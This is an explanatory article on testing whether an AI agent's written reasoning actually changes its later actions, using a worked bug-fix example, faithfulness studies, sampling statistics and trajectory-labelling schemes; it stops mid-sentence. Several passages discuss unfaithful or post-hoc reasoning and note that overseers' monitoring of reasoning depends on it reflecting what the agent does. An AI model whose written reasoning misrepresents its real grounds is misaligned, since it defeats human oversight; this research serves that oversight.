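# Measuring whether an AI agent's written reasoning changes what it does during a task

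## What an agent's reasoning is and how it could change a task's course

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many turns, calling tools such as a file viewer or a test runner and reading what they return. Before most actions, the model writes about what it has found and what it might do. Researchers refer to this text as reasoning, or chain of thought. The agent often appears to weigh options, notice mistakes, and change its mind as it writes. Some of this reasoning changes what the agent does next, but some only states a choice the model would have made anyway.

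Functional deliberation is reasoning whose presence or content changes the agent's later actions. Decorative narration is reasoning that an experimenter could remove or replace without substantially changing those actions. A redirection is a change in the agent's next action or strategy caused by its reasoning. All three terms describe cause and effect, so it is hard to tell from the record of a run whether they apply.

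### How an agent works, turn by turn

In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues divide an agent into a language model and a harness, which is the ordinary code around the model. The model only produces text. The harness builds the prompt, sends it to the model, finds the tool call in the reply, runs the tool and adds the result to the next prompt. It repeats these steps without human intervention until the task ends. One cycle of reasoning, action and observation is called a turn, and the full record of a run is called a trajectory.

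In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) represent a trajectory as a sequence of triples $(t_1, a_1, r_1), \ldots, (t_n, a_n, r_n)$, each consisting of a thought, an action and its result. They collected 120 trajectories from three agents that repair software, with 2,822 turns in all, or about 24 per trajectory. One agent was limited to 40 turns and another to 100. Newer agents can take more actions. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the company's coding agent might make hundreds of tool calls in response to one user message, and the prompt grows as the conversation does.

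The running example is an invented bug fix that takes 60 turns, which is not unusual. A program returns out-of-date values, and a coding agent spends the first thirteen turns reading and testing the parser, which converts input text into data. At turn 14 it writes "Wait, the fault is in the cache, not the parser", and then opens the file containing the cache, which stores earlier results for reuse. It spends most of the remaining turns there and fixes the bug. Did writing that sentence cause the agent to switch from the parser to the cache?

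The sentence can affect what the agent does because a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. When the model writes the command that opens the cache file, the sentence is already part of its input. After turn 14, the sentence can affect later turns in two ways. It can stay in the prompt, where the model reads it again, or it can have changed what the agent wrote or did at turn 14, which changes the history in later prompts. If the harness deletes the sentence, and the agent would have said and done everything else the same way without it, the sentence has no effect from turn 15 on.

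### Private reasoning, commentary and what stays in the prompt

Not all the text an agent writes between actions is reasoning in the same sense. *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models, distinguishes reasoning from progress updates. In its reasoning, the model restates the problem, tries approaches and abandons the ones that fail. A progress update is a short note, immediately before a tool call, that tells the person watching what the model has just found and what it will do next. The guide's example, which most readers would take for reasoning, begins "Confirmed the retry path never refreshes the expired token" and then announces an edit. If the developer asks for summaries of everything, nothing in the output distinguishes the two kinds of text. OpenAI's developer documentation makes a similar distinction between hidden reasoning tokens and visible messages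 labeled "commentary" or "final_answer".

Neither company gives its customers the raw reasoning. Customers can get a summary, and at Anthropic a different model writes it. So a developer who sees the turn-14 sentence on screen might be reading another model's paraphrase, or a status line meant for the user. Researchers can read and edit the original text only with models they run themselves, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.

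Like private reasoning, a progress update comes before the tool call, and the model gets the update's full text back on later turns. The update could therefore influence both that call and those later turns, so the loop's structure is no reason to treat progress updates as decorative and private reasoning as functional.

Retained reasoning is reasoning from earlier turns that is still in the prompt at the current one. How much of it there is depends on the model and on the developer's code:

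- The standard prompt formats of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 remove earlier reasoning and keep only the visible replies, as Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) explain in *Computation, Not Memory*.
- Claude Opus models from version 4.5 and Sonnet models from version 4.6 keep the reasoning of the whole conversation. Older ones keep only that of the turn in progress. But Anthropic counts everything up to the next user message as one turn, tool calls included. A 60-turn bug fix that starts from a single request is one turn by that count, and the cache sentence would stay in the prompt to the end on the older models too.
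- OpenAI changed its default with GPT-5.6. Earlier models do not see reasoning from before the current user request unless the developer has a model that allows it and asks for it. GPT-5.6 models see it automatically.

Reasoning is also lost by accident. Willison (2025) quotes a complaint from MiniMax, the developer of the M2 model, that many applications fail to send earlier reasoning back to the model, partly because a widely used OpenAI interface doesn't support this. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that switching models mid-conversation can also make earlier reasoning unreadable, and the service then omits it without returning an error. Anyone testing whether the turn-14 sentence affected turn 31 therefore has to check first whether it was still in the model's input.

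### Three roles for one sentence

Mouseli and Moayedi distinguish three things a passage of reasoning may do, and the cache sentence could be an instance of any of them.

The model may work out its next choice by writing the reasoning. In that case, at the start of turn 14 it was still likely to look at the parser again, and writing out the evidence and the conclusion changed its choice to the cache. In theory, this should sometimes happen, because a model can do only a limited amount of step-by-step computation before it produces a token, and writing intermediate steps lets it do more before it chooses.

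Written reasoning may affect an agent's later actions because it stays in the prompt. Suppose an agent writes that it suspects the cache, then opens the cache file at turn 14. It might have opened that file anyway. But when a test failure at turn 31 again points to the parser, the agent keeps working on the cache because the old sentence is still in its prompt.

An agent's written reasoning may instead describe a choice already made, without causing it. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents' plans and stated reasons for using a tool did not necessarily determine what happened, and could be plausible justifications after the fact.

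The roles can overlap. A sentence that had no effect on turn 14 may still affect turn 31, so calling it "decorative" means little without specifying which later actions it didn't affect.

Mouseli and Moayedi also showed that an experiment can separate computing from note-keeping. Their agent had to archive files without touching locked ones, while background events switched the locks and announced which file had changed but not whether it was now locked. Without reasoning, 22.8% of the small model Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. With reasoning at each turn, the figure was between 1.4% and 2.3%, and keeping the earlier reasoning in the prompt made almost no further difference. In a separate test on saved decisions, earlier reasoning reduced violations from about 5 to about 1 per 100 when the agent wrote no reasoning at the current turn. Most of the benefit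 in this experiment therefore came from computing. It is doubtful how far this result applies to the bug fix. The main runs lasted at most eight turns, and the agent had to combine events from different turns to work out which files were locked. An agent that has just received an error message naming the faulty file has much less to work out.

### Why reading the transcript cannot separate them

Suppose turn 13 ended with such a message after a test crashed, and the last line of the error report named a function in the cache file. In turn 14, the agent wrote a sentence about the cache and opened the file. It may have read the message, reasoned that the problem was in the cache, and acted on that conclusion. Or the message may have been a common cause, enough by itself to make the model both write the sentence and open the file, in which case the sentence had no effect on the action. The transcript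 would be the same either way. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out that when a model reasons before answering a question, the order does not imply that the reasoning caused the answer.

Reading turn 14 more carefully does not show whether the thought affected the action. Bouzenia and Pradel labelled about 14,000 pairs of neighbouring elements in their trajectories, recording, for instance, whether an action fits the thought before it and whether a result supplies information that the next action uses. Turn 14 would get good marks throughout, because the thought follows from the error message, and the action fits the thought and uses information from the message. The labels are useful for other purposes (mismatches between thought and action were rare but were associated with failure or higher cost). However, they record only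 whether the elements fit together, and in turn 14 they would fit either way.

When an agent does what it has just announced, that is also weak evidence of which role its reasoning played. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents do carry out the decisions they state, and that their failures come earlier, in drawing correct conclusions from their own reasoning. We should therefore expect an action on the cache to follow a sentence about the cache under all three roles. A mismatch would be stronger evidence. If the agent had written the sentence and then opened the parser file, the sentence clearly would not have settled the action.

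A worked example in Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* shows why it is hard to tell whether reasoning caused the action that followed it. A user asks for the revenue from 150 units at $50 each and how it compares with the monthly average. In one version Claude reasons only at the start, and in the other it reasons again after each tool result. Both versions call the calculator, then query the database, and both arrive at 44% above average. The example is an illustration for developers, not an experiment, but somebody who saw only the second version could easily conclude that the reasoning just before the database query caused it. Testing that conclusion requires a comparison with the same situation in which the reasoning is absent or altered.

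### The earlier tests on single questions

Researchers began making such comparisons before agents were common, using questions with one final answer. Lanham and colleagues started from a 2023 finding by Turpin and colleagues that the reasoning a model writes is sometimes unfaithful. They called reasoning faithful if it accurately represents the process behind the model's answer. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions, sampled 100 pieces of reasoning for each question, and then altered the text in four ways.

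Researchers first cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and asked for the answer at once. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of mostly easy science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Next they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. The tasks ranked in nearly the same order by how much the reasoning affected the answer. They also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to test whether extra computing time alone helped, and found no gain in accuracy. Finally, they reworded the reasoning and accuracy stayed about the same, so the benefit did not seem to depend on information hidden in the exact phrasing.

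They also found that more capable models relied less on their written reasoning on most of the tasks, perhaps because these models could do more of the work without it. On a set of logic questions, the answers depended on the reasoning more than on any other task except algebra, yet the reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point. An agent's reasoning can likewise change what it does without improving the result, and can even make the result worse.

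Later work has refined these tests and disputed what they prove. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) scores each reasoning step by its causal contribution to the answer. Across eleven models, steps that affected the answer were interspersed with steps that looked useful but had almost no effect on it. In Kimi-K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, over 30% of the steps on a set of mathematics problems had almost no effect, so a "Wait" in the text is weak evidence that the model actually reconsidered. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes a different kind of test, in which the experimenter plants a hint in the question and calls the reasoning unfaithful if it never mentions the hint. The paper argues that such reasoning can still be faithful. One of its checks replaces all of the reasoning with three dots to see whether the answer changes.

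Faithfulness is broader than the question about turn 14. Reasoning can affect an action and still give an inaccurate account of why the agent took it. It can also correctly describe the grounds for a choice without having influenced that choice.

### What is different about agents

In the 2023 experiments, the model had the whole question before it started, and its reasoning averaged four sentences. It received no new information between reasoning and answering. An agent gets a new observation at every turn, so its next action could be a response to that observation rather than a result of its reasoning.

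An agent's actions also change the situation it faces next. Suppose that without the sentence, the agent would have opened the parser file once more at turn 14, found nothing, and gone to the cache at turn 15. It would have reached the same outcome one turn later. Now suppose that it would instead have made a bad edit to the parser that happened to pass the tests, and stopped. In that case, the sentence determined the outcome of the task. The sentence changes the next action in both cases, so measuring its effect on that action alone would not distinguish them.

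Reasoning can also affect what an agent does many turns later. Bouzenia and Pradel labeled only connections between elements in the same turn or in consecutive turns, because more distant connections are hard to label systematically. Their labels would not capture the connection between a note written at turn 14 and its use at turn 31.

Interpretability researchers, who study how models arrive at their outputs, need to know which written steps are part of the process they want to explain. Developers care partly because they pay for reasoning. Anthropic charges for it as output even when it does not return the text, and charges again, as input, for whatever stays in the prompt. If the harness keeps the turn-14 reasoning to the end, that reasoning goes into 46 more prompts. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* reports that models largely kept their performance on single problems after the lowest-scoring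 half of the steps was removed. Developers would like to know whether an agent could also do without that many steps, though a step that has no effect now may record something the agent needs in a later turn.

Some people who oversee agents read the reasoning, or have another model read it, to catch unwanted behaviour before it does damage. How much they can learn this way depends partly on whether the reasoning influences the agent's actions at all.

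## Turning the question into a comparison with numbers

To test whether the sentence about the cache changed what the agent did, an experimenter can save the run just before the agent starts reasoning at turn 14 and let the model choose its next action many times from that point. The prompt stays the same, and only the reasoning differs. Each version of the reasoning is one arm of the experiment. If the agent opens the cache file much more often in one arm than in another, the difference is due to either the reasoning or chance.

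### Three distributions and the distance between them

Let $x$ be everything in the prompt when turn 14 starts, and let $\pi$ give the model's probabilities for what it writes next. In the no-reasoning arm the model acts at once, and the probability of an action $a$ is

$$P_{\text{none}}(a) = \pi(a \mid x).$$

In the fresh-reasoning arm the model writes new reasoning $r$ before every draw and then acts. The resulting distribution is an average over everything the model might write:

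$$P_{\text{fresh}}(a) = \sum_r \pi(r \mid x)\,\pi(a \mid x, r).$$

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Think?*, define these two ways of acting for an agent that may skip its reasoning on some turns. A question about one particular text needs another arm, in which the experimenter inserts the exact passage $r^*$ and the model goes straight on to the action:

$$P_{\text{passage}}(a) = \pi(a \mid x, r^*).$$

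Total variation distance measures the size of the shift between any two of these distributions. It is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\text{TV}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |P(a) - Q(a)|.$$

It is 0 when the two arms choose identically and 1 when they have no action in common. For the bug fix, suppose the experimenter finds the following (the numbers are invented):

| Arm at turn 14 | Edit the parser | Run the tests | Open the cache file |
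|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Fresh reasoning | 25% | 15% | 60% |
| The exact passage | 5% | 10% | 85% |

The passage shifts the choice by $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.65 + 0.10 + 0.75) = 0.75$ compared with no reasoning, and by $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.20 + 0.05 + 0.25) = 0.25$ compared with fresh reasoning. A shift of 0.75 means that however one pairs up runs from the two arms, the actions differ in at least 75 of every 100 pairs. So reasoning matters a lot at turn 14, but this particular passage adds less beyond what the model would probably have written anyway. If the harness lost the passage and the model reasoned again, it would still open the cache file 60% of the time.

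Even the 0.25 may not make this passage unusual, because the fresh-reasoning arm is an average over many texts. If each fresh text fully determined the action and 60% of them led to the cache file, any text in that 60% would give the cache file 100%, a distance of 0.40 from the average. A fair test measures the same distance for a few dozen fresh texts, drawing several actions after each, and checks whether the passage's distance is unusually large compared with theirs.

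Turning off an agent's private reasoning may not create a true no-reasoning arm, because the agent can also reason in its visible replies. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) sorts the private reasoning and visible output of each turn into eight categories, such as retrieving information, interpreting it and verifying a result. The visible output changed markedly between no reasoning and low reasoning effort, which suggests that agents move some of their interpretation of tool results into private reasoning when they have it. In the file-locking experiment by Mouseli and Moayedi, 72% of Qwen3-8B's visible replies contained a short note of reasoning even though the model had just reasoned in private. For their no-reasoning condition, they ended the prompt with a label for the command so that the model wrote only the command. They caution that this compares two interfaces, and that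 the model does less computation in the no-reasoning one. Some of the 0.75 in the example could come from putting the model in an unfamiliar format.

When an agent has only a few possible actions, experimenters can read the probability of each one directly instead of drawing actions repeatedly. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied an agent that moves left, right, up or down through a small text maze. They could stop its reasoning at any point, force it to choose a move and read the probabilities from the model's output scores. This method doesn't work for a coding agent, because its commands are many tokens long and have too many variants to list. Cheng and colleagues instead score only the action the agent originally took. They compute its average log-probability per token with and without the reasoning, and use the drop to measure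 how much the action depends on the reasoning. In their tests on successful runs, the drop closely followed how often the model reproduced the action when they drew it again, and it takes much less compute than repeated draws. However, it covers only the original action. If opening the cache file becomes less likely, experimenters can't tell from the drop whether the agent would edit the parser or run the tests instead.

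### Choices to make first

The shift depends on what the experimenter counts as an outcome. The next action is the easiest to measure, but the agent may reach the cache a turn or two later even without the passage. To study strategy over several turns, an experimenter could measure how often the agent opens the cache file by turn 17. The rate might be 90% without the passage and 97% with it (again invented numbers), a shift of only 0.07. The final outcome, such as whether the agent fixes the bug, usually matters most to the people who use the agent, but measuring it means running the rest of the task many times, and random differences between runs have more turns to build up.

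The experimenter then has to group actions into classes. If every distinct command is its own class, two searches with slightly different wording count as different actions, and even identical arms will seem far apart. Grouping too coarsely hides real differences. If editing the parser and opening the cache file both count as "working on a source file", that class accounts for 80% of actions in the no-reasoning arm and 90% with the passage, so the shift falls from 0.75 to 0.10. Merging classes can never increase the distance, so a small shift between coarse classes is weak evidence that the reasoning had no effect.

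*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) provides some evidence about which differences matter. Six models each ran 19 office-type tasks ten times. On a scale from 0 to 1, repeated runs of the same task by the same model had an average similarity of 0.87 in the order of tool calls and an average agreement of 0.69 in the arguments given to the tools. Conditions with more consistent tool order had a success rate of 90%, against 61% for the others, while agreement on arguments did not predict success. Even so, the tool's name is not enough to define a class in the bug fix, because the agent opens the parser and the cache with the same file viewer and only the argument differs. For coding agents, a class should probably combine the type of action with the file it affects. The eight categories in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* would not separate parser from cache either, because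 reading either file counts as retrieving.

Cheng and colleagues count two actions as the same if they reduce to the same standard form. If commands vary too much for that, another language model can group them, preferably without knowing which arm of the experiment each one came from. Either way, the experimenter should fix the groups before looking at the results, because someone with enough freedom to regroup the actions can make almost any shift larger or smaller.

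The last choice is whether to measure the total effect or the direct effect, and it matters for every turn after the one with the passage. To measure the total effect of the cache sentence on turn 31, the experimenter removes it at turn 14 and lets the agent carry on from there, even if later actions and observations change. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter deletes only the sentence, keeps every later action and observation as it was, and has the agent choose its action at turn 31. Cheng and colleagues measure something close to a direct effect by removing all reasoning after a chosen turn while leaving the original actions and results in place. Their method can show that the model no longer needs the text, but not that the text never mattered, because the actions it may have caused are still in the prompt and may by themselves lead the agent back to the cache.

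Total effects are difficult to measure because agents in different arms soon face different situations, so turn 31 in one arm may not be comparable to turn 31 in another. In addition to running whole episodes, Mouseli and Moayedi therefore had models complete saved prompts in which they changed only chosen parts.

### Who can run the comparison

The fresh-reasoning arm needs only repeated requests with the same history. The no-reasoning arm needs a way to turn reasoning off for one turn, and the exact-passage arm needs a way to insert text where the model's reasoning goes and have the model continue from it. With an open-weights model, which anyone can download and run, researchers can do all of this by editing the prompt.

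Google, like OpenAI and Anthropic, gives customers only summaries of its models' reasoning. Google's *Gemini thinking* lists "low" as the lowest setting for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers who manage the conversation themselves must send Gemini's encrypted reasoning back unchanged. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* lists "none" as a reasoning effort for some models, so outsiders can compare fresh reasoning with no reasoning on those models.

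Anthropic restricts its newest models more. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 reject requests to turn thinking off. All Claude models since version 4.6 reject replies that the developer has started for them, so a developer can't supply a passage and ask for the action that follows. Claude Fable 5 still lets a developer require a tool call, which makes the reply start with the call and contain no reasoning, but Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 don't. Claude Haiku 5.5 allows thinking to be off at most effort levels, but turning it off in the middle of a long series of tool calls may not give a clean comparison, because the service might also remove earlier reasoning from the prompt.

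Since August 2026, Anthropic has also checked, for some models and accounts, whether a developer has changed anything that came before a block of reasoning. If so, the request fails unless the developer agrees to have the reasoning removed. Anthropic says the check is meant to stop people from copying its models' abilities by extracting their reasoning. The check also limits research, because outsiders can build only the fresh-reasoning arm for Claude Fable 5.2.

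DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* is an exception, because a test feature lets the caller write the beginning of an answer and supply reasoning to go with it. Most published measurements will probably still come from open models, which are some months behind the best commercial ones, and it is uncertain how well the results apply to those commercial models.

### How much identical runs differ

Two runs of the same agent on the same task usually differ, so comparing one run with the passage and one without it shows almost nothing about the passage's effect. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times under each of twelve configurations on a benchmark of 500 software problems, producing 60,000 trajectories. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in the share of problems solved, depending on the configuration.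 Results varied about as much at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most probable token, but in practice rounding errors and the way servers group requests still change some tokens.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs separate within the first 1% of the trajectory. For one model, the median pair of runs first differed at the fifth token, or at the 56th with temperature 0. In one example, two runs at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning about a bug in Django, a web framework. Then one wrote that it would search for a certain class, and the other that it would check the source code. The first searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded. The researchers present this as a small difference in wording that grew into opposite outcomes. They may well be right, but everything after token 93 was also free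 to vary. To find out whether the wording mattered, they would have to continue many runs from each of the two phrasings and compare the results.

Averages over many tasks hide much of this variation. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools on visual tasks, success rates across three complete reruns had a standard deviation of 1.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for Kimi 2.6. Results for individual tasks are much less stable. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted 107 planning and optimization problems in three identical evaluations, solving 47 at least once but only 14 all three times. In *WatchPoint* (2026), about 12% of web development tasks flipped between success and failure across two runs at temperature 0 that should have been identical. Stable benchmark averages therefore don't show that a single decision, such as the one at turn 14 of a bug fix,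 would be the same in a rerun.

Fixing the reasoning does not remove the variation either. In *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026) kept the reasoning before an agent's first tool call fixed and had the model write the call 16 times. Another language model then grouped the calls by purpose. The 16 calls fell into about three groups on average, although about 30% of the reasoning texts produced only one. Because a piece of reasoning often doesn't determine the exact tool call, $P_{\text{passage}}$ needs repeated draws, like the other distributions. However, the texts came from failed runs, where the model may have been unusually unsure what to do. Three groups could also mean that the reasoning nearly determined the call, since 14 of the 16 calls could be in one group, with one call in each of the others.

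With few draws, chance alone produces a shift. If two arms both had the 25/15/60 split of fresh reasoning and the experimenter drew 20 actions from each, the measured distance between them would average about 0.16. At 200 draws each, it would still be about 0.05. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) reports an example from a system of several agents that suggests diagnoses for rare diseases. The developers removed, one at a time, agents that run after the system has ranked the diagnoses and so cannot affect the ranking. Accuracy still moved by up to 2.4 points because each test ran the whole system again. Someone who didn't know how the system was built might have concluded that one of the agents was lowering accuracy. It is therefore worth running one arm twice, without any change, to measure how large a shift chance alone produces.

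### How many runs it takes

To compare how often two arms choose a given action, with true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the usual approximation for the number of runs per arm is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. If the agent opens the cache file in 20% of runs in one arm and 60% in the other, the formula gives $7.85 \times 0.40 / 0.16$, or about 20 runs per arm. For 20% against 30%, it gives about 290 per arm. Halving a difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. In the invented example, about 47 runs per arm would be enough to distinguish the passage's 85% from the 60% for fresh reasoning.

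This many runs is practical when measuring a single next action, since each run is one short continuation from a saved prompt. When measuring final outcomes, each run has to finish the rest of the task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. The typical spread between runs of one pairing was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairing averages. When two pairings were compared using three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that reliable comparisons would take roughly 39 to 113 runs per arm. They were comparing whole agents, which one might expect to differ more than the same agent does with and without one sentence.

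Testing a single action also misses part of the shift. To test the whole distribution, an experimenter can pool the actions from both arms, randomly reassign them to arms several thousand times, and compute the distance between the arms each time. If the random assignments rarely produce a distance as large as the observed one, chance is a poor explanation for it.

### Showing that a passage has no effect

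Calling a passage decorative means claiming that its effect is zero or close to it, and failing to find a difference is not enough to support that claim. Suppose the agent opens the cache file in 4 of 20 runs with the passage and 4 of 20 without it. The observed difference is zero, but the 90% confidence interval extends about 21 percentage points in each direction. A passage that raised the rate from 20% to 40% could easily have given the same result.

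An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The experimenter first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would still count as no effect for the purpose at hand, and then has to show that the true difference lies inside it. In practice, the whole 90% confidence interval must fit within the margin. If the true difference is zero and both arms choose the action at rate $p$, an 80% chance of passing with margin $\delta$ requires about

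$$n \approx \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

runs per arm. With a base rate of 20% and a margin of 10 points, that is about 275. A margin of 5 points takes about 1,100. So it takes more than ten times as many runs to establish that the passage did nothing (within 10 points) as to establish that it raised the rate from 20% to 60%. Studies with 20 or 30 runs per arm can find important passages, but they can't certify unimportant ones.

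The right margin depends on what the claim is for. A developer who wants to save money by deleting old reasoning may accept a 10-point change in how often the agent opens a particular file first. But if the agent deletes a customer's data in 1% of runs, the same margin would allow reasoning that raises that rate to 11%. A passage could also leave the rate of opening the cache file unchanged while making the agent run tests more often and edit the parser less often. A claim that the passage is decorative therefore needs a bound on the distance between the full distributions of actions, not just on the change in one action's rate.

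Mouseli and Moayedi give an example of such a bound. They found that keeping earlier reasoning made almost no further difference to Qwen3-8B (0.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval that included zero). They also calculated, with 95% confidence, that the effect of keeping reasoning was at most 7.6% of the effect of writing it at each turn, which is good evidence that old reasoning added little in that task. For Qwen3.5-9B the bound was 44%, so old reasoning could have had almost half the effect of new reasoning.

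### Many turns, and turns from the same run

An experimenter who doesn't know in advance where the agent changed its mind may test every turn. If the reasoning had no effect at any of 50 turns, tests at the 5% level would produce 2.5 false alarms on average, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 92%. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests and require significance at the 0.1% level. That raises the number of runs needed to tell 20% from 60% from about 20 per arm to about 43, which is still manageable. A less strict alternative controls the expected share of false alarms among the turns flagged as significant. With either method, chance tends to exaggerate the largest measured shift, so the experimenter should estimate its size from a new set of runs.

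Draws from one saved prompt are independent of each other, but they only provide information about that prompt. Two hundred draws at turn 14 can show what the passage did in this bug fix, but estimating how often an agent's reasoning redirects it requires turns from many runs. Turns within a run are not independent. If the agent misreads the error message at turn 13, the mistake may affect its reasoning and actions for the next twenty turns, and counting those as twenty independent pieces of evidence would overstate what the experimenter knows. When $m$ turns come from each run and the correlation between any two of them is $\rho$, the effective number of observations is the actual number divided by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 10 turns from each of 30 runs and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the 300 turns provide about as much information as 107 independent ones.

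Mouseli and Moayedi's experiment on saved prompts used this broader design. They took 400 prompts per model and had the model produce its most probable command in each arm, so their evidence came from the variety of situations rather than from repeated draws. The 400 prompts came from only 144 episodes for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Qwen3.5-9B, so they calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing whole episodes at random, with all their prompts, and recalculating the effect each time.

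## Labelling trajectories to find possible turning points

Testing every turn of a 50-turn run takes about 4,300 continuations, with about 43 in each of two arms at each turn. In most of those turns, the agent probably continues what it was doing. Researchers can test fewer turns by first reading the trajectories and labelling the turns where the agent wrote that it was changing strategy, or did change it.

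Combining those two labels gives three kinds of turn worth examining. In an announced change, the agent writes that it will do something different and then does it, as at turn 14 of the bug fix. In an empty change, it writes a similar statement but continues as before, for instance by editing the parser again. In a silent change, it switches strategy without first writing that it will.

### From a log to a set of labels

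The labeller first has to split the run into units. Turns are the obvious choice, but logs don't always separate them cleanly. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a labelling tool that converts six log formats into ordered lists of steps. If a log puts several cycles of thinking, searching and reading into one block of text, the tool can separate them and leave the enclosing block unselected, so that nobody labels the same text twice. A single label for the whole run would hide the mismatch in one of the paper's examples, where a group of agents answered a trivia question correctly even though one of them had reasoned that a man was a software engineer and then reported that he was an actor.

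The next step is to label text and behaviour separately, because someone who has just seen the agent open the cache file will tend to read the sentence before it as a decision to open it. One labeller should see only the reasoning and record whether it announces a change in strategy, while another should see only the actions and record whether the strategy changed. A third label records what the agent had just received, such as an error message, and a short program can often assign it.

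The instructions have to specify in advance how to label borderline cases, such as whether "maybe I should check the cache at some point" counts as announcing a change. Another borderline case is running the tests after an edit, which is a different action from editing, but most people would call it the same strategy.

### Measuring agreement

Two people then label the same sample of turns without seeing each other's answers. The share of turns on which they agree can be misleading, because two people who almost always answer "no change" will agree most of the time whatever they read. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

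$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each person assigned labels at random at their own usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two people label 200 turns. They both mark the same 40 as announcing a change, each marks 10 more that the other doesn't, and neither marks the other 140. Their observed agreement, $p_o$, is 0.90. Each person marked 25% of the turns, so the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is $0.25^2 + 0.75^2 = 0.625$, and kappa is 0.73. Now suppose each person marks only 10 turns, and only 2 of those are the same. They still agree on 92% of the turns, but kappa falls to 0.16. Changes of strategy are rare enough that a high percentage of agreement can hide poor agreement about which turns announce them.

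Published agreement figures are mostly well above that. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports kappas between 0.78 and 0.94 for its main labels. However, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then checked them against the full run. Starting from the same draft probably raised their agreement. For *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), people labelled failed coding runs by starting at the failing test and tracing back to the earliest decision that led to it. Two people independently labelled a random 15% of the runs, and their kappa for that earliest decision was 0.73.

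A high kappa shows that the instructions produce consistent answers, but those answers can still be wrong, since two people can make the same mistake for the same reason.

### What the published schemes can detect

Bouzenia and Pradel labelled several relations between consecutive thoughts in 40 trajectories from each agent. A thought is a follow-up if it naturally continues the previous thought, a divergence if it turns to a different line of work, and a contradiction if it conflicts with what the agent wrote before. In their example of a contradiction, which closely resembles the cache sentence, the agent first blames one function, and then an error report leads it to blame another.

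Consecutive thoughts contradicted each other in 1.4% of pairs for the agent RepairAgent and at most 0.1% for the other two, OpenHands and AutoCodeRover. They diverged in 6.3% of pairs for RepairAgent, 8.1% for OpenHands and 1.4% for AutoCodeRover. Consecutive actions diverged much more often, in 18% to 24% of pairs. Even if every diverging or contradictory thought came with a diverging action, the minimum share of pairs with a diverging action but no such thought would be 10% for RepairAgent, about 16% for OpenHands and about 19% for AutoCodeRover. Many of these unannounced changes are probably ordinary moves from one phase to the next, such as from finding a bug to fixing it, which an agent has little reason to announce.

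In 12 of 30 failed RepairAgent runs, at least one action didn't fit the thought before it, compared with 1 of 10 successful runs. This is partly because the failed runs were longer, averaging 40 turns rather than 22, and so had more chances to contain a mismatch.

*How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* labels an agent's private reasoning and visible output separately, using the same eight categories: framing the task, planning, retrieving information, interpreting it, deriving a conclusion, producing the deliverable, verifying, and recovering from a problem. The same turn might therefore count as recovering in the reasoning and retrieving in the action. Recovering is the most promising category for finding turning points because it includes abandoning one approach for another. But it applies only after something has gone wrong. For example, running a test counts as verifying, and responding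 to a failed test counts as recovering, so the failed test, rather than the agent's reasoning, could always explain what the agent does next.

How often agents recover also depends on the harness. When Kimi-K3 worked on the same software tasks in different harnesses, the share of its visible output in the recovery category differed by about 20 percentage points. Several harnesses started tasks in the wrong Python environment, which caused errors that the agent had to deal with. Someone comparing turning points across harnesses could easily mistake such a gap for a difference in how agents deliberate.

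The same paper uses a separate label, "padding", for text that does nothing to advance the task, including narration of an action just before the agent performs it. Passages with this label are natural candidates for decorative narration.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, compare the tool calls an agent declares with the ones it makes. They wanted to find models that behave like Claude Sonnet 4.5, possibly because developers had trained them on its outputs, a practice known as distillation. One possible sign is that two models depart from their own declarations in the same way. A model acting as judge uses five labels:

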